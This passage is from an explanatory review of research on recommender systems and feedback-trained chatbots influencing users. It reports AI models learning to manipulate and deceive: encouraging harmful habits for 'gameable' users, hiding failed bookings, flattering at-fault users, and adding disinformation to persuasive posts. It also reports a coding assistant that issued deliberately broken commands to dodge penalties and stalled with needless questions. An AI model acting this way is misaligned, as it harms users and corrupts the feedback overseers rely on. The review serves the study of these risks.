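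Two companion experiments changed the content of the Facebook feed instead of its order. One reduced like-minded content and had no detectable effect on attitudes. The other removed reshared posts and, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, didn't change political attitudes either.

Gauthier and colleagues found a change on X only among people who switched to the algorithmic feed, not among those who switched away from it. They attribute this difference partly to whom people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after the algorithm was off, so the posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. They found no significant effect on party identification or on hostility toward the other party.

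In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) experimented on X without the company's help, using software that reordered participants' feeds as they browsed during the 2024 presidential campaign. The software used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them up for some people and down for others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt slightly warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more felt slightly colder.

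In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube. It showed real YouTube videos, with YouTube's recommendations altered to be politically balanced or slanted. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on people's opinions about policy.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants | Length | Effect on attitudes |
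|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Algorithm replaced by newest first | Over 20,000 on each platform | Three months | None detected |
| Like-minded sources, Facebook | Posts from like-minded sources cut by about a third | 23,377 | Three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Newest first replaced by algorithm, or the reverse | About 5,000 | Seven weeks | About five percentage points more likely to prioritize Republican issues with the algorithm; no comparable change in reverse |
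| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts moved up or down | 1,256 | Ten days | About two points on a 100-point scale of warmth toward the other party |
| Liu and colleagues, YouTube-style site | Slanted or balanced recommendations | Nearly 9,000 in four experiments | Short sessions | Little or none |

### Why the results differ

Meta's users had spent years with the algorithmic feed before the experiment removed it. If the feed had already shaped their opinions or their choice of whom to follow, three months without it might not undo that. The X experiment also found no effect from removing the algorithm, but it did find one from adding it. So the Meta results are good evidence that switching off a feed's algorithm for a few months does little to people's politics, but weaker evidence about how the algorithm affected people when they first joined.

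The experiments also changed different things. Switching to a chronological feed alters nearly everything a person sees, and some of the changes may cancel out. Guess and colleagues' participants saw more untrustworthy content but, on Facebook, less incivility. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts most likely to affect how people feel about the other party, and measured that feeling. This makes an effect easier to find, but the result is only weak evidence of the total effect of X's algorithm.

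Results also depend on which outcomes a study measures. On X, the algorithm changed which issues people thought important and what they thought of current news stories, but not which party they identified with. Opinions on a new investigation or a distant war probably change more easily than party loyalty, so a study that measures only party loyalty may miss a real change. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also had different owners, users and ranking rules, and nobody has run the same experiment on both at the same time.

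The null results from large experiments rule out big, fast effects, but experiments like these would have trouble detecting slow ones. Suppose a feed shifts some attitude by a tenth of a standard deviation per year. After three months, the difference is 0.025 standard deviations, and a simple comparison of two equal groups totalling 23,000 people would fail to reach statistical significance about half the time. Adjusting for people's earlier answers can improve those odds. If the drift continued at the same pace for five years, it would reach half a standard deviation, which is large for a political attitude. It might also level off, as the change in clicks on Google's ads did, and three months of data can't show which would happen.

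None of the political experiments tested whether people's new views led them to click more, so they don't show whether a platform gains from changing those views.

### A changed user or a changed model of the user

Experiments that measure engagement are also hard to interpret when the recommender keeps learning. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that it becomes difficult to know whether the recommender has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the recommender has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

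Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, study a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in spring 2022 to persuade people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late. For about a week, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user as soon as one of the videos appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

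The campaign backfired. The group with the boost used the app 14.75% more late at night than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. Overall use stayed about 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks after the campaign before the difference faded, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Those averages include many people the campaign never reached, since only 18% of the treatment group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Luo and colleagues estimate that the reminder raised late-night use by 93% that week among people who saw it because of the boost. That is a large response to one video of under 30 seconds, when the average user's feed serves about 400 videos a day.

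Luo and colleagues argue that the celebrity campaign changed the recommender rather than giving people a taste for staying up late. The recommender had rarely shown some users anything like these videos, so it had little data on whether they would enjoy them, and the campaign supplied that data. In the two-item feed, this would be like a user who always had an 80% chance of clicking on type C but had never been shown it. After the boost showed them one C item, the feed began showing more, and clicks rose although the user's tastes stayed the same.

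To separate the two explanations, Luo and colleagues split viewing in each category into two parts:

$$\text{Played} = \text{Recommended} \times \text{Conversion rate}$$

The conversion rate is the share of recommended videos that the user watches. Suppose someone is recommended ten celebrity videos a day and watches five. If they are later recommended twenty and watch ten, the recommender has changed what it serves, but the user responds as before. If they are still recommended ten but now watch eight, they may have become more interested in celebrities.

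Luo and colleagues then scored 38 categories of video by how often each had appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in its fans' feeds before the campaign. The more closely related a category was, the more its share of recommendations rose. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share for games was 3.9% higher than in the control group, while the share for books was 2.4% lower. Conversion rates rose in almost every category, but the rise was not significantly related to celebrity content. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, conversion should have risen most in the related categories.

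This is good evidence that the recommender changed, but weaker evidence that the users didn't. Luo and colleagues attribute the general rise in conversion to the system choosing better videos within each category, but users who had become more attached to the app would produce the same rise. They reply that such users should also have watched more live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, and live-stream viewing didn't change. But a person can form a habit of watching short videos in bed without taking any interest in live streams, and the effect on late-night use lasted longest, which fits a bedtime habit. They also argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns and not change the mix of categories, but a user could form a habit while the recommender was also learning. They concede that they can't fully rule out a change in users.

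Their theory also predicts that the system should learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. It had already learned what the heaviest viewers liked, and they expected its estimates of the lightest viewers' tastes to be fairly certain. The results follow this pattern, though the differences between groups aren't statistically significant. The share of celebrity content in recommendations rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the two groups just below the heaviest viewers, by 0.6% in the two lightest groups, and hardly at all among the heaviest viewers.

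The platform could settle the question by restoring its profiles of treated users to their state before the campaign and training the recommender without the campaign's data. The extra use would then disappear if the campaign had changed the model, and remain if it had changed the people. Showing both groups identical videos for a time, as Google did with its ads, would also work.

In "Digital Addiction", people who had cut their app use for three weeks kept using the apps less afterwards. Some of the lasting reduction could have come from feeds that fitted them less well, rather than from changed preferences, because the recommenders had less data on them.

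### Do better recommendations narrow what people watch?

In several of the simulations, recommenders that learn from clicks made users' tastes narrower or more alike. Companies can directly test a related question, whether better recommendations concentrate viewing on fewer titles. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the experiment. All of the researchers worked at Netflix.

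The study measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each title's share. If two titles split all the viewing equally, the index is 0.5, and if four do, it is 0.25. With the improved recommender, the index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Viewing moved away from the most popular 5% of titles toward moderately popular ones, while the least popular half barely gained.

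Viewing hours also rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2%. By some measures, people liked the average title slightly less than before. They were a little less likely to watch a title for 30 minutes or to its end, and they gave a thumbs-up to a slightly smaller share of the titles they played, although the ratio of positive to negative ratings didn't detectably change. Aridor and colleagues think this may be because the better recommender persuaded people to try titles they would otherwise have skipped. Subscribers still finished more titles in total.

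Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model of how recommenders handle uncertainty. When a recommender has little data about a title, it recommends popular ones instead. As it gets better at learning from limited data, it can match people with moderately popular titles, but it still has too little data on the least popular ones. This would explain the shift without any change in people's tastes, because the recommender finds more of what they already like.

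This result is hard to reconcile with a strong narrowing effect, but the experiment didn't test for one. It compared two versions of a mature recommender, so it can't show how concentrated viewing would be without recommendations. Concentration across an audience is also different from narrowness in one person. If 100 people all watch the same ten titles and then each switches to a single title of their own, the index falls from 0.1 to 0.01, although every person's viewing has narrowed. The rise in the number of titles per person is evidence against that here, but the count doesn't distinguish ten thrillers from ten titles in different genres.

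### Testing for a learned strategy

In Adomavicius and colleagues' sitcom experiment, people's ratings shifted even though the researchers had made up the predictions and no system had learned anything. The field experiments also don't show that a system learned to change preferences, since X's algorithm could have led people to follow activists just by ranking posts for immediate clicks.

To test for a learned strategy, a platform could extend the comparison of short and long horizons with a third version of the recommender:

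1. One version learns only from the next response.
2. Another learns from responses over many weeks.
3. The third looks equally far ahead, but its training uses a path-specific objective, which gives it no credit for clicks gained by changing users' tastes.

The platform would randomly assign users to the three versions. Each version would have to train on its own users' data, which isn't usual in A/B tests. The experiment should last several months, since the gap between Kuaishou's long-horizon system and its older method took about 100 days to level off.

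To measure people's tastes separately from how well the recommender knows them, the platform could reserve a few slots in every feed for videos drawn at random from a common pool. Better targeting couldn't explain a change in how people respond to those videos. The random videos might also influence people, but they would do so in all three groups. At the end, everyone would get the same feed for a few weeks to check whether the differences between groups lasted.

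If the long-horizon version changed tastes more than both of the others, and in directions that raised later engagement, the most likely reason would be that it received credit for changing them. If the two far-sighted versions changed tastes equally, the changes would probably be a side effect.

The comparison depends on how well the platform can forecast what people's tastes would have been without the recommender. If the forecast is poor, the path-specific version might still receive some credit for changing people, and the difference between the two far-sighted versions would shrink. A null result would then be hard to interpret, so the researchers should first check on simulated users that the objective removes the incentive. They would also need participants' consent, because one group would use a system that the researchers suspect learns to change its users.

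## Do chatbots trained on user feedback learn to manipulate their users?

In simulations, chatbots trained on user feedback do learn to manipulate their users. When some simulated users approve of harmful replies, small language models learn to write them, and some learn to do so only for those users. Most of these experiments show a model exploiting what a user already wants or doesn't know. They provide much less evidence about whether a chatbot would learn to change what its users want.

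Like a recommender, an assistant trained on user feedback learns from its users' responses, so it can raise its score by influencing them, although the two systems are otherwise set up differently.

| | Recommender | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A choice among existing items | New text, written for one person |
| Usual reward | Engagement, such as clicks and watch time | Approval, such as a thumbs up |
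| What earns credit | The next response or, in some systems, hours or weeks of later behaviour | Usually one reply or a short conversation |
| Information about the user | Mostly a record of past behaviour | What the person has written, sometimes with notes from earlier chats |

A feed can only encourage a gambler with items already in its catalogue, but an assistant can write the encouragement itself, mention the gambler's own circumstances and make things up. Before it gets any user feedback, it has also learned a great deal about persuasion from the enormous amount of human writing it was trained on. Kasirzadeh and Evans's learner had to discover its strategy from clicks, whereas an assistant only has to learn which of the responses it can already write will get approval.

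The short horizon reduces the risk of manipulation, because an assistant scored on single replies, like the myopic feed, has no direct incentive to build up a taste that would raise its scores next month.

### Paid raters and end users

Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each reply. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to pick the higher-scoring reply. The developers then train the assistant to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. The assistant learns whatever earned the raters' approval, including habits that only made its replies look good.

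Traditionally, paid raters judge replies to other people's questions. The assistant has no information about the individual rater, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. End users judge replies to their own questions, may be hoping for a particular answer, and have often told the assistant a lot about themselves. Companies still have good reasons to want this feedback, since it is free and could help an assistant adapt to each person.

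### Four ways to get a thumbs up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from such users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and put it in four situations.

| Situation | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
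|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk: a user describes a temptation, such as drinking or theft | Support for giving in | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance: the booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice: a user wonders whether to try something harmful | Later replies, if the user tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
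| Political questions: a user reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 opening prompts. Training then repeated these steps:

1. The current model replies to simulated users in a batch of fresh prompts.
2. Another language model takes the user's perspective and rates each reply from 1 to 10. The reward is the average rating, weighted by how probable the rating model finds each number.
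3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from replies marked good or bad and needs no paired comparisons, makes the first group more likely and the second less.

Before it was trained on user feedback, the model behaved well in almost all conversations, except for some action-advice ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after this training.

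Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, meaning that the model gets approval through manipulation or deception instead of by helping.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, which it hadn't done during training. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply by appealing to the user's well-being, even on prompts they chose to make this as hard as possible. Some passages suggest an intent to manipulate, but they are cautious about treating these as proof, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what actually produced its answer.

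### Two users in a hundred

Only some people who talk to a chatbot about drinking want permission to drink, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded encouragement, and others, who rewarded sound advice. The descriptions of gameable users included hints that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice.

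To see why this pays, suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises a gameable user's rating by $g$ and lowers anyone else's by $l$. If $p$ is the chance that this user is gameable, encouragement earns more when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

If $g$ and $l$ are equal, encouraging a user gets more reward than advising them properly only when $p$ exceeds one half. If 2% of users are gameable and the model cannot tell which, it gets the most reward by never encouraging anyone. But if 90% of gameable users and only 1% of the others show a particular sign, about 65% of the people who show it are gameable. The model then gets the most reward by encouraging those people and advising everyone else properly.

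A model can identify gameable users by any trait that correlates with being gameable. In one version of the experiment, half of the users were gameable, and the only difference in their descriptions was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the descriptions called users gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, both kinds of user started with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

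Ordinary checks are badly suited to catching this. A reader of 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no gameable users, and would otherwise usually see one, two or three. Average satisfaction doesn't reveal the problem either, because the model is pleasing both groups. A standard benchmark is worse than a random sample, since its questions probably don't contain the signs that set off the behaviour.

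Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, and one for toxic language. Scores often didn't change even when all the users in training were gameable, and with 2% gameable users they were no different from the original model's. A language model acting as a judge could spot the overt cases, but only when it read replies to prompts like those used in training, which outsiders usually don't have.

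### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. In therapy-talk, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. Adding the removed conversations back as negative examples didn't reliably improve on dropping them.

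In the booking test, filtering backfired. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, a falsehood users would have discovered anyway. Instead, it learned to discourage them from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often missed this, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

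In the therapy-talk and political conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned to write harmful replies. It seems to have generalized from borderline conversations that the judge let through.

### When the model can't tell users apart

A model can also face users who want different things, with few signs of which user wants what. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied this in a method that trains empathetic chatbots using a simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. About a quarter of the method's standard simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this share set to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%.

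They tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left this figure about the same. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by three or four points.

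The trained models could still tell the two kinds of poster apart. They also approved more often of people who weren't at fault, so the gap between the groups didn't close. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training had lowered the bar for approval for everyone.

Asking for honesty didn't help much. When at-fault posters asked to be told if they were wrong, approval still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points when they didn't ask. These figures are averages over the runs with 24.6% and 50% validation-seekers.

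By the inequality above, a quarter of users can determine how the model treats everyone only if they gain more than three times as much from approval as the others lose. That is plausible here because the other simulated users seem to have lost little. Zhang and colleagues report that the model rarely tried challenging them during training, so their reactions seldom discouraged approval.

When the user's goal was stated during training, the model targeted people much as Williams and colleagues' model did. It approved of posters seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. Stating goals therefore doesn't solve the problem, and most real users wouldn't state them anyway.

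Zhang and colleagues also examined six usable chatbots that other teams had released after empathy training. Five were more likely than the models they were built from to approve of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. For one, Kardia-R1, the approval rate rose from 30% to 64%. The chatbots differ from their original models in several ways, so these comparisons can't show whether empathy training caused the increases. The researchers had also predicted that two particular chatbots would show the effect, but only one clearly did.

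### Winning over an audience

Companies may also train models to persuade people who aren't the model's users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou trained each model on the winning versions, and in a second method also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments.

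The trained models usually beat the originals, and harmful content rose on nine of ten measures, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose the most, by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. With the second method, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, while the posts became more popular.

The paper's summary pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these figures come from different models and methods. According to its tables, the 4.9% gain came from Llama with the second method, while the 22.3% rise came from Qwen with the first method, which gained only 2.4 points in votes.

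El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated audience chose it 55.9% of the time, which is some evidence that simulated audiences can predict people's choices. But the result doesn't show that deception sold the products, because the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. That increase is too small to explain most of the gain unless the automatic detector missed many misrepresentations.

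### When preference training makes flattery worse

Paid raters can also reward agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on their preferences makes a model more likely to agree with a user's mistake. Suppose a prompt $x$ contains a false belief. Let $A = 1$ if the reply $y$ agrees with it and 0 if it corrects it, and let $r$ be the reward model's score. In the ideal case, RLHF turns the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ into

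$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. Agreement becomes more common exactly when it goes together with $e^{\beta r}$ among the original model's replies:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\ e^{\beta r}\right) > 0.$$

For light training, this reduces to a comparison of two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid A = 1] > \mathbb{E}[r \mid A = 0].$$

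In words, flattery grows if the replies that agree with the mistake score higher on average than the replies that correct it.

For example, suppose that every agreeing reply scores 1, every correcting reply scores 0, and the original model agrees 20% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ the trained model agrees about 40% of the time, and with $\beta = 2$ about 65%. If the original model agreed only 1% of the time, $\beta = 1$ would raise this to less than 3%. A model that is already confident of the facts rarely flatters, so training has little flattery to amplify. Under heavy training, the average score can be misleading, because a few agreeing replies with very high scores can affect the result more than the average does.

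Shapira and colleagues trace the scores back to the raters. The relevant measure of bias is the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one, rather than the share of comparisons the agreeing reply wins. For example, raters might pick the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, where the correction is superb. The agreeing reply would then win 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds would be slightly negative, so light training would reduce flattery.

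To check how often real reward models favour sycophancy, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. Public reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. As the number of replies to choose from grew, picking the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, where the correcting replies scored higher. Preference training therefore doesn't have to increase sycophancy.

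Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the replies, since someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer replies that repeat it. End users do both, so if the conjecture is right, training on their feedback should produce more flattery than training on feedback from independent raters. The researchers didn't test this.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement at its original level. In the example above, it would be 1, which exactly cancels the advantage. This method requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

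### How far the simulations go

The experiments provide good evidence that training on user approval can teach a model to give harmful replies if it is able to produce them and some users reward them. Several teams have found this with different models and training methods. But the researchers told the simulated users what to reward, so the experiments can't show how many real people would reward the same things. Williams and colleagues reply that 2% of users is enough, but this holds only if the model has some cue that identifies those users.

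The effect of model size depends on the situation. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of Williams and colleagues' situations and trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy-talk (the rank correlation with size was −0.84) but more in action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72). Further tests traced the reversal partly to whether the prompt described the model as a therapist, and partly to whether it stated the user's weakness or left the model to infer it. Applying either result to a model hundreds of times larger would be a guess.

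The training method matters too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, so training could mostly reinforce replies the model already tended to write. Williams and colleagues picked the highest- and lowest-rated conversations from a large pool, which gives a rare harmful reply more chance of entering the training data. In therapy-talk, the larger models also found safe ways to earn high ratings. Williams and colleagues had expected stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but these results suggest that the effect depends on which replies the method explores and what else earns a high rating.

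Real people's feedback may be less consistent than a simulated user's. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) tried to improve models using the complaints and corrections in real chat logs, with mixed results. But Williams and colleagues cite research by Wen and others in which training on human judgements taught models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. Those people were raters in a study, so the stakes were much lower than in therapy-talk.

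Some evidence also comes from a product, Cursor's coding assistant. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains the assistant on users' responses and releases new versions as often as every five hours. The assistant learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the system discarded those examples and so never penalized them. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. In both cases the model exploited the scoring system rather than a user's weakness. The engineers caught the second problem because the overall rate of edits was falling, but a habit confined to 2% of users would hardly have changed that rate.

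Developers are also starting to train assistants with simulated users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses simulated users to improve assistants before real people use them, and reports that taking the reward directly from the simulated user works better than asking a separate judge. A developer who takes the reward from the simulator has to worry about the model gaming it, regardless of how real people behave.

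### Exploiting a want or creating one

The simulated pharmacist wanted permission to take the medicine before the model said anything. With the person booking a trip, the model only had to hide the error, not change what they wanted. Williams and colleagues therefore call this behavior "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in someone's preferences or values.

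The frozen-tastes test gives the same result. The therapy-talk and political conversations last for a single reply, so training doesn't reward the model for how the user feels afterwards. Freezing the user's wants and retraining would therefore produce the same behaviour. That behaviour can still do harm. A model that encourages a gambler every day may well strengthen the habit as a side effect, even though training never rewarded that effect.

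Action advice comes closest to rewarding the model for changing the user. The user starts out unsure about a harmful choice, the model's reply makes that choice more likely, and the user's good experience of it raises later ratings. If the reply couldn't affect the user's decision, the model would have much less incentive to hide the drawbacks. But the change is one decision within a two-turn conversation, and Williams and colleagues call the setup unrealistic because the harmful choice always turns out well in the short term.

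*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that assistants that learn each person's preferences might gradually shift them in commercially or politically useful directions. This would be like teaching a user to like B, and it would need a reward that counts what users do much later. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to training becoming unstable over longer conversations, so the result is weak evidence about what a better method would find.

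## What is known about user feedback in deployed assistants and its effect on people?

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered people. The company said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was partly to blame. Experiments since then have shown that a flattering assistant can change how people judge their own conduct. Nobody seems to have shown that a deployed assistant learned to change its users because the change would raise its scores later.

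### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its assistants by reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behavior) and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

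Changing the weights can have this effect even if every signal stays the same. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. If the ratings carry 20% of the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. If they carry 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training favours it. OpenAI didn't publish the actual weights.

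The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

The tests before launch had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. Like the training, the A/B test had the weakness of relying on users' approval, which had also hidden the harm in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

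OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early.

OpenAI wrote this account itself within a week of the rollback. Several things changed at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift.

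### A longer horizon as the remedy

OpenAI's shorter post of April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would help if people enjoy flattery at first and come to dislike it. But an assistant scored on how satisfied people are next month can also raise its score by making them easier to please, as Carroll and colleagues' long-horizon recommender did.

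Neither post explains what "long-term satisfaction" measures, and much depends on it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being, with rewards for delayed outcomes such as less regret and steady progress toward goals. They admit that such outcomes are hard to observe and that training tends to drift toward whatever signal is plentiful. Regret can also be a misleading measure, since Alice would report none after her assistant soothed away her worries about junk food.

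Neither post mentions advertising or specifies whether return visits earn reward in training. The longer one lists "usage patterns" among the results that OpenAI compares in A/B tests before a launch, so how much people use a new version can affect whether the company releases it. Recommender platforms also run this slow outer loop of testing and release. Anderson and colleagues claim that usage-based pricing and retention goals push assistants further toward pleasing people, but they are reasoning from incentives, not from a developer's disclosure about its training. OpenAI's posts describe its practice in spring 2025, so they don't show how it or its competitors train assistants in late 2026.

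### What one flattering conversation does

The best evidence that flattering replies change people comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how common such replies are in 11 widely used models. They tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts like those Zhang and colleagues used, all from posters whom readers had voted to be at fault. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

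The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The endorsing version of the chatbot was about as agreeable as leading commercial ones. Afterwards everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing.

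| Experiment | People | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply credited to a person or to an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each figure is the average after an endorsing reply minus the average after a critical one. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author significantly affected these judgments, although people trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it. In messages to the other party in the conflict, 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

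Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from the critical chatbot talking people out of their position rather than the flattering one hardening it. The study also measured intentions right after a single conversation, so it doesn't show whether anyone later failed to apologize or how long the effect lasted.

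For a developer, the more important result may be that people preferred the flattery. They rated endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. This creates an incentive to flatter, but not necessarily an incentive to change people's judgments. Someone whose opinion of the conflict couldn't change would presumably still enjoy hearing that they were right and rate the reply highly. The 6–9% gain in trust is closer to a change in people that would be rewarded later, because a person who trusts an assistant more may rate its next answers more generously, though nobody measured whether this happens.

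According to Fortune (2026), none of the companies whose models Cheng and colleagues tested commented directly on the study.

This kind of influence can also do good. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, the opposite of what happened to Bob.

### Weeks and months of use

There are fewer long studies, and their results are less clear. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on their loneliness, social health or relationships. Those who talked to it reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one and two weeks (1.95 against 1.46 after the first week). That could mean the chatbot encouraged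 them to seek company, or that it left them wanting more than it could give.

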